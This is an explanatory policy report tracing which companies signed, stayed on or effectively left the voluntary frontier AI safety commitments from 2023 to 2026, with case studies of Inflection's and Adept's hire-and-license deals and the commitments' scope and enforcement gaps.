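# Which companies joined and left the frontier AI safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

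## What a commitment roster records and how its turnover is counted

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to take particular precautions when it builds and releases advanced AI systems, though no law requires it to. Governments have collected these promises since July 2023, when the Biden White House announced the first group of companies. Another White House round followed later that year. These two rounds were followed by the commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the European Union's Code of Practice, a set of commitments from New Delhi, testing agreements between US officials and individual developers, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026.

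Each named set of safety commitments in this report has a roster, which is the published list of organisations that have agreed to it. A signatory is any organisation on a roster, whether or not anyone signed a document on its behalf. For example, the seven companies whose senior people affirmed eight principles at the White House in July 2023, as the law firm Kelley Drye recounted in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, count as signatories.

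The promises vary in kind. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they are mostly practices. Companies commit to red-teaming (having people attack a model to find out what harm it could do), protecting unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make a model work) from theft, and publishing a report on capabilities and limitations with each significant release. The full text of the Seoul commitments appears in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents. Each Seoul signatory undertakes to write and publish its own safety framework, a policy on which model risks it measures and what it does when a threshold is reached. If no safeguard can bring a risk below the threshold, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. A Seoul promise therefore consists of the common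 text and the company's own document, but the roster covers only the common text.

A roster lists names attached to a text and a date. It does not record whether a signatory trains advanced models or has done what it promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on their conduct and called the lack of any monitoring mechanism "a key design flaw" of the 2023 commitments. It found that, two years on, it was still highly uncertain from the public record what the companies had done.

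### Who keeps a roster, and why names stay on it

In practice, the government that hosts the web page keeps the roster. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official page for the Seoul roster. Its update log has two entries, neither for a removal: first publication on 21 May 2024, and the addition of more organisations on 7 February 2025. AGORA collected its copy in September 2024, with 16 names, so it preserves the roster as it stood before the additions. Dated copies like this one make it possible to work out who joined when.

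The 2023 White House commitments are harder to track. The text refers only to "several companies", and the accompanying announcement lists their names. The document is now on an archive of the Biden White House website, where nobody is likely to remove the name of a company that leaves.

Neither text has a procedure for leaving. In the White House document, companies "intend" their commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether a regulation qualifies, and it isn't clear whether a state or European law would. The Seoul text has no expiry clause, and it doesn't require a company to keep building advanced models to remain a signatory. A name comes off the list only if the company asks or the government decides to remove it. Neither has an obvious reason to do so, because the company would draw press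 coverage for abandoning a safety pledge and the government would shorten its own list.

Staying on also requires little of a company, because of how both texts define their scope. Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out at the time that this left out any system merely as capable as GPT-4. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. The first reading covers a great many later models, while the second covers only a model more powerful than everything already on the market. The Seoul text covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company that stops building such models can neither keep nor break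 most of its promises, because it has no models they apply to. A few duties remain, such as the White House commitment to prioritise research on societal risks, which doesn't depend on the company having a model in scope.

### Legal standing in the United States

The White House commitments "lack any enforcement mechanism", as the law firm WilmerHale wrote in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*. In principle, regulators can still pursue a broken public promise as deception. Kelley Drye argued in 2023 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, may act against a company that breaks a promise made to consumers in any public forum, and that the states have virtually identical powers. Its best precedent is a run of FTC cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring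 Europeans' data to the United States. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* summarises the legal test as whether a material representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. In a January 2024 post, FTC staff wrote that companies selling access to AI models must keep commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", though the post was mainly about privacy, not safety testing. The main obstacle is the wording of the commitments. It would be much harder to prove that a company failed to "prioritize" research than that it released a major model without the promised report, provided the model was in scope. Federal interest in such cases has gone up and down. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* describes a policy of reviewing past FTC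 orders and setting aside those that "unduly burden AI innovation", yet on 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed a probe into alleged unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). California went to court that November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem every major lab has identified. The complaint opens with OpenAI's own assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, not with a pledge to the White House or at Seoul. Whether a roster promise by itself counts as a statement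 to consumers still appears untested.

### Frontier training, and how to tell that it has stopped

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. That level rises quickly. GPT-4 was at the frontier in July 2023 and is far behind it in 2026. Each roster also sets its own threshold for what counts as a frontier model, as the White House and Seoul wordings show.

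Frontier training means training new frontier models from scratch. This requires a long, expensive run that turns a very large body of data into a base model, a general model that developers then tune for conversation, coding or other work. A company that only sells other developers' models or tunes them for a particular use, such as banking, isn't doing frontier training.

Companies don't always announce that they have stopped, so outsiders work from four sorts of evidence.

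- **The company's own statement.** This is the best evidence when it exists. It often arrives as talk of a new focus on business customers, and then somebody has to decide whether the company has given up training or only changed its sales pitch.
- **Loss of the training team.** Large training runs depend on a fairly small group of people with experience of them. If the founders and most of the researchers leave together for one employer, the company probably can't carry on as before, although it could in principle hire again.
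- **No new base model.** A few quiet months mean little, since developers can go a long time between base models and may train some that they never release. The evidence gets stronger as the gap lengthens, and much stronger if the company starts building its products on a competitor's model.
- **Estimates of training compute**, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a standard language model a common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Outsiders can compare the result with the leading models of the same year. When the company publishes neither figure they are guessing at both, and a low estimate is evidence of a small model, not of a company that has quit.

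Without a clear statement, any one of these signs is weak evidence, but an empty release page and a departed team together are fairly convincing.

A company that keeps training its own models but falls well behind the leaders still counts as an ordinary signatory until there is evidence that it has stopped training new general-purpose models. Its new models may fall outside the Seoul definition, but treating that as an exit would require a capability cut-off that neither text supplies, and the company's status would change with every release by a competitor.

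### Formal exit, substantive exit and lapse

People use "left" for several different events.

A company makes a **formal exit** when its name is removed from a roster or it publicly states that it is withdrawing. For example, if a hypothetical company, Alder AI, posts a letter on its website saying that it no longer accepts the commitments, its formal exit dates from that letter, even if the government's web page still lists the company for another year.

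A **substantive exit** happens when a signatory stops frontier training, or another company absorbs it, but its name stays on the roster. Suppose a large software company hires the founders of Birch Labs and most of its researchers, and pays to license Birch's technology without buying Birch itself, an arrangement known as a hire-and-license deal. What remains of Birch sells a customer-service tool that runs on another company's model. The roster still lists Birch, which may not have broken any promise.

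A **lapse** occurs when a company remains a signatory and still trains frontier models, but misses, weakens or deletes what it promised. Suppose Cedar Systems promised a safety report with every major release. It would lapse if it then released two models without one. It would also lapse if it deleted from its safety framework its commitment to halt training above a certain level of risk.

A company can lapse without breaching its commitments. Under the Seoul text, a company's approach "may evolve" as long as the company tells the public what changed and why. If Cedar weakened its framework and published an honest explanation, it would still comply with the letter of the agreement, but the change would count as a lapse because Cedar would be promising less than before. A company can also receive more than one label over time. If Birch had missed a deadline for its safety framework months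 before its researchers left, it would have lapsed first and made a substantive exit later.

### Retention and overlap

Two simple ratios measure how far one roster resembles another. Call the earlier roster A and the later one B. Retention is the number of names on both, divided by the number on A:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

Overlap is the number of names on both, divided by the number on either (statisticians know this as the Jaccard index):

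$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two invented rosters have five names each. A has Ash, Beech, Elm, Larch and Oak; B has Ash, Beech, Elm, Pine and Yew. Three names are on both, and there are seven different names in all. Retention is 3/5, or 60%. Overlap is 3/7, or about 43%.

Retention and overlap can differ widely when one roster is much longer than the other. If B grows to twenty names, of which only Ash, Beech and Elm are on A, retention is still 60%, because B still has three of A's five names. Overlap falls to 3/22, about 14%, because the two rosters now have 22 distinct names between them. Swapping the order of the rosters can also change retention, but not overlap.

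Ratios from lists this short call for caution, since a single name moves retention by about 14 percentage points on a roster of seven, the number of companies the White House announced in July 2023. Neither ratio captures substantive exits. If Beech stopped frontier training between the two announcements but both governments listed it anyway, retention would still be 60%.

### Counting rules

This report counts Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as one company. Counting them separately would add a false departure and a false arrival whenever one roster lists Google and the next lists Google DeepMind.

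A company that changes its name, or that merges and goes on training under a new one, keeps its place on the roster. If B listed Elm as "Elm Intelligence" and a reader counted it as a newcomer, retention in the five-name example would drop from 60% to 40% and overlap from 43% to 25%, even though the same companies had signed. A company that keeps its place may still have made a substantive exit, which depends on whether it still exists as a developer and still trains frontier models.

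A company missing from a new roster remains a signatory of the old one unless it withdraws. Larch and Oak are missing from B, but they are still bound by A to whatever extent they ever were. They may have refused to join B, they may not have been invited, or B may have come from another government that had a different kind of company in mind. A retention of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the companies quit.

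## The White House rosters of 2023 and their later additions

The first roster came out of a series of meetings in the spring and summer of 2023. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) set out the administration's starting position that the country had to reduce AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. That May, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, four companies that the White House placed "at the forefront of AI innovation". A second meeting, on cybersecurity, followed at the companies' request, and in June Biden met AI experts in San Francisco.

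On 21 July the administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a post by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list includes all the companies that attended the May meeting and three others.

The White House presented the commitments as a stopgap. In July it called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and in September officials described a second set as "an important bridge to government action" while they drafted an executive order. By then they had consulted 20 other governments, including the UK, which was preparing a summit on AI safety. On 12 September, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House chief of staff Jeff Zients announced that eight more companies had joined: Adobe, Cohere,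 IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

### What the companies did

| Company | Joined | Main AI business at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | July 2023 | Cloud computing; its own Titan models |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | The Claude models |
| Google | July 2023 | PaLM 2 and other models; cloud computing |
| Inflection | July 2023 | Pi, a personal chatbot running on its own models |
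| Meta | July 2023 | The Llama models, which anyone could download |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Cloud computing; products built on OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | GPT-4, ChatGPT and the DALL-E image generators |
| Adobe | September 2023 | Design software; the Firefly image generator |
| Cohere | September 2023 | Language models for businesses |
| IBM | September 2023 | Business software and consulting; some models of its own |
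| Nvidia | September 2023 | The chips on which most developers train |
| Palantir | September 2023 | Data-analysis software for governments and companies |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | Software for managing customers |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | Labelled data for training other companies' models |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | The Stable Diffusion image generators |
| Apple | July 2024 | Phones and computers; models to run on them |

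Most of the companies that joined in July developed the largest models. The July text lists five models as markers of the frontier (GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2), all from companies on the roster. Microsoft fits this description least well, since it relied mainly on OpenAI's models at the time.

The September cohort is much more mixed. Cohere was the only company whose main business was large language models, and Stability AI was known for image generation. The others sold chips, labelled data or business software, and some also had smaller models of their own. This affects any later count of departures, because a company that never trained frontier models can't stop training them. For the same reason, little can be inferred from Palantir's continued presence on the list.

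More of the September 2023 signatories than the July ones joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026 to build and share open-source security tools. Of the 37 founding members Raj lists in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, five came from the eight September companies (Adobe, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce) and only Microsoft came from the seven July companies. The alliance exists to promote open models in cybersecurity, so the difference probably reflects commercial interests more than anyone's view of the 2023 commitments.

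### How the White House chose, and who was missing

The White House published no selection criteria with either announcement. It called the companies "leading", and its *Administration Actions on AI* used the phrase "on the leading edge of AI", but neither description is easy to apply as a test.

Existing contact with the administration seems to have helped companies get onto the rosters. In May 2023 the White House announced a public evaluation of AI models, to be held at DEF CON, a hacker conference. According to the Benton Institute's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation*, the participants would include Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, on a platform developed by Scale AI. By mid-September, seven of those eight companies were on a White House roster, all except Hugging Face, which hosts models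 released by others. But these were also some of the best-known companies in the industry, so the White House would have ended up with much the same rosters if it had simply started from a list of well-known names.

The White House doesn't seem to have strictly required signatories to be American either. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the 2023 signatories "15 leading U.S. AI companies", but Stability AI had its headquarters in London and Cohere is Canadian (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

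Several developers of the time appear on neither list. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in spring 2023, released its first model at the end of September, after both rounds. Elon Musk announced xAI nine days before the first roster, and the company had no model until November. Timing is enough to explain both absences, since neither company had a product on the market during either round.

Adept's absence is harder to explain. Former OpenAI and Google researchers founded the San Francisco start-up in 2022 to train models that operate software on a user's behalf. By the time of the first roster, it had been running for more than a year and had raised several hundred million dollars, but it never signed. Character.AI, which ran a popular chatbot service on its own models, was also missing.

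The White House didn't publish a list of the companies it had approached, so outsiders can't tell whether an absent company, such as Adept, declined or was never invited. Adept's absence shouldn't count against it, and the company shouldn't appear in any tally of those that joined and then left.

### The eight commitments

In the July document, the White House sets out eight things that the companies undertake to do:

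1. Red-team their own models, with help from independent experts, for every major release. The testing has to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, tool use and the control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias.
2. Share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and set up or join a forum that develops common standards.
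3. Guard unreleased model weights like their most valuable trade secrets, with access only for staff whose jobs require it and a programme for detecting insider threats.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Mark AI-generated sound and images with a watermark or a record of origin, and provide a tool that checks whether a given item came from their system. Written text falls outside this promise, and so does anything readily recognisable as artificial, such as an assistant's default voice.
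6. Publish a report with each significant release, including the safety evaluations, the model's limitations, its effects on fairness and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may hold back findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop and deploy frontier AI systems that help with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and support education about AI.

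The scope clause, with its threshold of the "current industry frontier", applies to five of the eight commitments. Those on red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reports cover only models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". Information sharing, research on societal risks and work on society's greatest challenges have no such limit. So the commitments that an outsider could most easily check do not apply when a company's models are behind the leaders.

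No released model was in scope on the day of the announcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) concluded that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. The clause also mentions "any currently released models", followed by the five examples. This favours the wider reading, in which "current" means current as of July 2023, though a company could still defend the narrower one.

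The eighth commitment is odd for a safety pledge because it promotes more frontier AI. Judged by its heading alone, a signatory that stopped training frontier models would fall short. Under the softer explanatory text, companies need only "support research and development" of such systems, which they could do with grants or computing time.

None of the eight commitments has a deadline. Under the duration clause, they last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Some depend on outside oversight of commercial systems, but an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) noted the lack of detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. OpenAI reprinted the full list, including the duration clause, on its own website in *Moving AI governance forward*, so regulators have at least one case where a company published the commitments itself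 instead of leaving them on a government page.

### What changed in September

The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) described the second set as mirroring the first. The two sets have the same eight headings, the same duration clause, and the same detailed wording for commitments three to eight, but their scope clauses differ.

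The September 2023 text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Each company's threshold therefore depends on its own best model rather than the industry's.

The change in wording makes a large difference to companies behind the frontier. Suppose that two developers, one that signed in July and one that signed in September, each release their best language model so far in late 2023, and that both models are slightly weaker than GPT-4. The July signatory's model is out of scope, so the commitments don't require the company to red-team it or publish a report on it. The September signatory's model is in scope because it is better than anything the company had built before. The White House gave no reason for the change, but a likely one is that Cohere could have kept releasing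 language models for years under the July wording without any of them being in scope.

The new clause has its own gaps. It is unclear what baseline applies to a signatory with no generative model, although its first one would presumably be covered. The clause would not apply to a company that only builds products on other developers' models. It also would not cover a cheaper model slightly weaker than a company's flagship, however many people used it.

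The September text also adds qualifications. According to its introduction, companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. Red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies need to address the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible, since Adobe, for example, doesn't have to test an image generator for help with nerve agents, but each company decides for itself what is relevant. The reference to contracts could matter a good deal for firms such as Palantir and Salesforce, which handle customers' data under contract. The September text also omits July's opening statement that companies "have a duty" to make their products safe.

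Overall, the September companies promised somewhat less, but their promises covered a wider range of their own models. From then on, the White House treated all 15 companies as signatories to one set of commitments. That is fair for counting signatories, but judging whether a particular company kept its commitments requires knowing which text it signed.

### Apple and the end of the list

It is unclear which terms Apple accepted. On 26 July 2024 the White House announced that Apple had "signed onto the voluntary commitments", in a release mostly about agencies meeting the 270-day deadlines in Biden's executive order. The White House published no separate terms for Apple. Reuters reported the news in the same way, describing Apple as joining 15 other firms (Ayyub and Shakil, *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*).

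The choice of text matters for Apple because it had just announced its own language models, including one small enough to run on a phone. These models were well below the 2024 frontier. The September clause would cover each one that improved on Apple's previous best, while the July clause, if the frontier is taken to move over time, would probably cover none. The September wording would suit Apple better, given its position in the industry, but the announcement does not settle which text applies.

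Apple appears to have been the sixteenth and last signatory. The White House named no other new company in its July 2024 release, and the administration left office in January 2025 without announcing another. Mistral, xAI and Adept did not join, although all three had released models by the summer of 2024, so timing no longer explained their absence.

### The company policies for Bletchley

Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The summit's website carried responses from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Counting Google DeepMind as Google, these are the same seven companies that made the White House commitments in July. Adept, Mistral, xAI and several of the eight companies that joined the commitments in September attended the summit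 but did not appear on that page.

The British request covered nine areas. Six were close to White House commitments: red-teaming, reporting on models, security of weights, vulnerability reports, labels for AI-generated material and research on risks. The other three were monitoring for misuse, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what precautions a developer will take as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had published a scaling policy of this kind in September 2023, and the idea became central to the Seoul commitments six months after Bletchley. The companies at Bletchley had no common text to sign. Each was responsible only for its own document, and some of those documents mostly described existing practice.

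### The Frontier Model Forum

The second White House commitment is to "establish or join a forum". Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the Frontier Model Forum. In their founding statement, reproduced by Longterm Wiki (2023), they invited other frontier developers to take part. The founders were the same four companies whose chief executives had gone to the White House in May.

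Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments were announced. The Forum's undated *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the current members. Its *Publications* page, which includes news and runs to July 2026, has no later notice of anyone joining or leaving, although a quiet departure might not have been reported. The Forum therefore includes every July signatory except Inflection, most of whose staff had left for Microsoft two months before Amazon and Meta joined. It doesn't include Apple or any of the eight companies that signed in September.

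The capability test doesn't explain why the Forum's membership is so small. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months", so a developer roughly a year behind the leaders could pass. xAI presumably met that standard by 2025. The Forum doesn't publish applications, so it's unknown whether xAI or anyone else has tried to join.

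The Forum's other membership conditions are stricter than the White House's. An applicant must have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of frontier models. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to at least three years of financial support. Supervision is weak because member firms fund the Forum through fees and their representatives make up its operating board.

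The Forum has done some of what the second commitment envisaged. It announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, 20 months after its founding, and in February 2026 it reported on the sharing of threats and vulnerabilities. Otherwise, it has mostly published papers on testing, security and safety frameworks.

In September 2026, three of the four founders were planning a stronger body. OpenAI said on 15 September that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed sources, put the launch at the end of the year or early 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a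 Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that the model was FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. She added that her outlet had not verified the report and that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the authority would have.

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of the same report, gives more detail on the plan's origins. The White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

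One of the proposed authority's tasks would be to work out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made, including those from 2023. No organisation has had that job so far. The planners didn't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, and they had yet to settle the rules for membership. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the plan and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by setting up another body.

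## Inflection, Adept and other developers that stopped frontier training, 2024 to 2026

Inflection is the clearest case of a company that remained listed as a signatory after the people who trained its models had left. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of its staff and licensed its technology without buying the company. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, as did Google with Character.AI in August, but neither start-up was a signatory. Stability AI, Scale AI, 01.AI and Magic were all signatories whose standing changed for other reasons, and it's doubtful that all four should be counted as having stopped frontier training.

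### Inflection's money and models

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Their product was Pi, a free chatbot meant for relaxed, supportive conversation. Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt backed the company, which reached a $4 billion valuation when it was barely a year old, according to Observer's *Inflection AI's Second Act With CEO Sean White* (2026). OODAloop's *Inflection AI reveals new team and plan to embed emotional AI* (2024) puts its total funding at $1.525 billion.

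Inflection trained its own models from scratch and planned to continue at a much larger scale. *Inflection-2*, its November 2023 announcement of the model of that name, invited engineers to join "as we scale 100x from here". Inflection-2.5, which followed on 7 March 2024, was the company's last large model before the deal. Inflection claimed that this model came close to GPT-4 while using 40% of the training compute.

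Pi never had enough users to pay for a hundredfold increase. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ranked Pi tenth of 14 chatbots by UK web visits, with a share of at most 5%. Pi's traffic barely grew in early 2024, while that of many rivals grew quickly. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions from such a small user base were unlikely to fund Inflection's future models.

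### How the hire-and-license deal worked

The letter of intent between Microsoft and Inflection is dated 1 March 2024, six days before Inflection-2.5 came out. The companies announced the deal on 19 March. The CMA described the parts of the deal but redacted the amounts, so the figures below come from press reports based on unnamed sources.

1. **A waiver.** Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claim against Microsoft for recruiting the staff. Microsoft paid about $30 million for this, according to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. The job offers depended on the waiver being in place.
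2. **The job offers.** Microsoft made offers to employees individually, and no offer depended on anyone else accepting. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist. Most of the 70 employees moved with them, as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reported.
3. **A licence.** For about $620 million, Microsoft got the right to use Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection still owned its models and could license them to others.
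4. **Credit.** Microsoft already provided Inflection with a line of credit. It loosened the conditions and increased the amount available. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* gives the size of the renegotiated line as $140 million.
5. **Help with the handover.** Microsoft agreed to assign some of the people it had just hired to give Inflection engineering support for a transition period.

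Under the handover agreement, Inflection got its former engineers on loan because it needed them to keep its own systems running. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters. Meanwhile, Inflection was trying to shed computing capacity and wanted a partial refund from CoreWeave, its cloud provider, according to Daily Maverick.

Much of Microsoft's $650 million went to Inflection's investors. Those in the first major round were to get 1.5 times their investment, and those in the $1.3 billion round of 2023 were to get 1.1 times, while keeping their shares. Paying everybody on those terms would cost nearly $1.8 billion, far more than Microsoft paid. According to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, Inflection was going to cover part of the gap with cash it already had. Some investors may also have had different terms. The company was returning money that could have paid for another training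 run.

Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection would have brought no material synergies, because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi's users or brand. In Fortune, Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, pointed to the regulatory challenge that a full acquisition would have faced. These explanations for not buying Inflection are compatible, because a company that mainly wants the staff has little reason to invite a merger review over a product it would close.

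### What the UK competition authority found

The CMA opened a formal inquiry on 16 July 2024 despite the deal's structure, and Microsoft argued that there was no merger to review. Microsoft said it had hired individuals who chose to resign, and that the licence only protected them from lawsuits for using what they knew. Inflection kept Pi, its intellectual property and control over what to do with both.

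The CMA disagreed, reasoning that AI models go out of date quickly, so existing models and patents have little competitive value without a team able to develop them further. Hiring that team, with its shared knowledge, could therefore count as acquiring a business even if the buyer took nothing else. The CMA found that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting the same number of people on the open market, because this group already had projects and ways of working together. It concluded that Microsoft had "substantively acquired" Inflection's capacity to develop chatbots and foundation models, the large general models on which chatbots and other products are built. It still cleared the deal on 4 September, because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

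The CMA's findings are probably the best outside evidence on whether Inflection made a substantive exit. The CMA had internal documents from both companies and testimony from Suleyman, and it had no stake in who was on the White House or Seoul rosters. But it was investigating what Microsoft had gained. Inflection was still free to hire a new team and start again, and its new management says it did.

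### Whether Inflection stopped training

On the day of the deal, Inflection AI said in *The new Inflection* (2024) that it would "lean into" its AI studio business, building and tuning custom models for commercial customers. These customers would also be able to use Inflection-2.5 through Microsoft's cloud. Sean White, formerly head of research and development at Mozilla, became chief executive, and Hoffman stayed on the board. Pi remained available, but in August 2024 Inflection announced a cap on free users' messages to reduce the load on its chips.

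White's position on frontier models is unclear. In Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), the interviewer reminded him that he had spoken elsewhere of no longer focusing on next-generation frontier models. White replied that Inflection would not compete to build systems with 500,000 or a million chips, and he called the pursuit of human-level AI a distraction. But he also said that the company was "still generating" models with more parameters than before, and described them as state of the art. He counted Inflection among "the seven companies" leading in frontier models, which is the same number as on the July 2023 roster, although he didn't mention the White House.

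If White was right, Inflection had stopped competing at the frontier but was still training large models a year after the deal. His account is open to doubt because he was promoting a company that sells models, and because he also claimed that Amazon couldn't train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, three months after Amazon had launched its Nova family. A higher parameter count also doesn't show that a model was trained from scratch or was near the frontier of 2025. The company's chief technology officer wrote that March of having to build a new team and extend the existing technology for business customers (Mittal (2025), in *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot*), which is too vague to settle either point.

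Inflection's 2026 announcements don't require a new base model. In July Inflection AI (2026) launched Pi Journeys, a version of its chatbot for people going through changes such as parenthood or a new career, and credited it to new approaches to memory and fine-tuning. Its research page, *Shaping the future of Personal Intelligence*, mentions distillation from its own foundation models, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Observer reported in August that the company had about 60 staff and hadn't raised new funding since the founders left. The headcount is close to its old level, so the lack of new funding is stronger evidence that Inflection has stopped frontier training. Frontier training runs have become much more expensive since Inflection last tried one.

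Inflection probably stopped frontier training in practice on 19 March 2024, when its training team left. The evidence for this is the departures, the surplus computing capacity and the lack of new funding. Inflection seems never to have said plainly that it had given up training, and White's 2025 interview suggests that it had not.

### A place on the Seoul roster, and no safety framework

Inflection announced its new management team on 20 May 2024. The next day, the British and South Korean governments named it among the 16 companies that had joined the Seoul commitments, nine weeks after it lost most of its researchers in March. Nobody has said why Inflection was included. The governments may have begun inviting companies before March, or they may have reused the list of firms that had sent policies to Bletchley. The new managers may also have wanted to show that Inflection was still a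 serious developer.

Each Seoul signatory was to publish its safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of these frameworks. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Inflection among the signatories that had not published one. Inflection was still in that group in the December 2025 version, though Nvidia, which also had no framework in March, had published one by then. Inflection doesn't appear to have published a framework since.

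Inflection had written a safety policy for the Bletchley summit in 2023, but under its previous management and before the Seoul text existed. How to describe the missing framework depends on how reliable White's interview is. If Inflection had stopped frontier training, the framework would have covered models it no longer made. If it was training state-of-the-art models in March 2025, it had lapsed on its commitment, which is more serious.

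### Adept and Character.AI, which had signed nothing

Adept's exit closely resembles Inflection's. In January 2024 the company described its Fuyu-Heavy model as the third most capable in the world at handling text and images together. On 28 June 2024 it announced that its co-founders and some of the team were joining Amazon, which would also license Adept's technology. Semafor later reported a licence fee of about $330 million.

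Adept was more candid than Inflection about training. It explained in its announcement that pursuing both general intelligence and a product for businesses would have required significant attention to raising money for its foundation models. It chose the product, which would run on its existing models. This implies that Adept couldn't, or didn't want to, pay for the next generation of models, though it did not rule out all future training.

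Adept never joined the White House roster, and it isn't among the Seoul names that AGORA preserved. A count of exits based only on these rosters would include Inflection but miss Adept, although their deals came three months apart and worked in much the same way. Such counts leave out developers that governments never listed, a group likely to contain a disproportionate share of small companies short of money.

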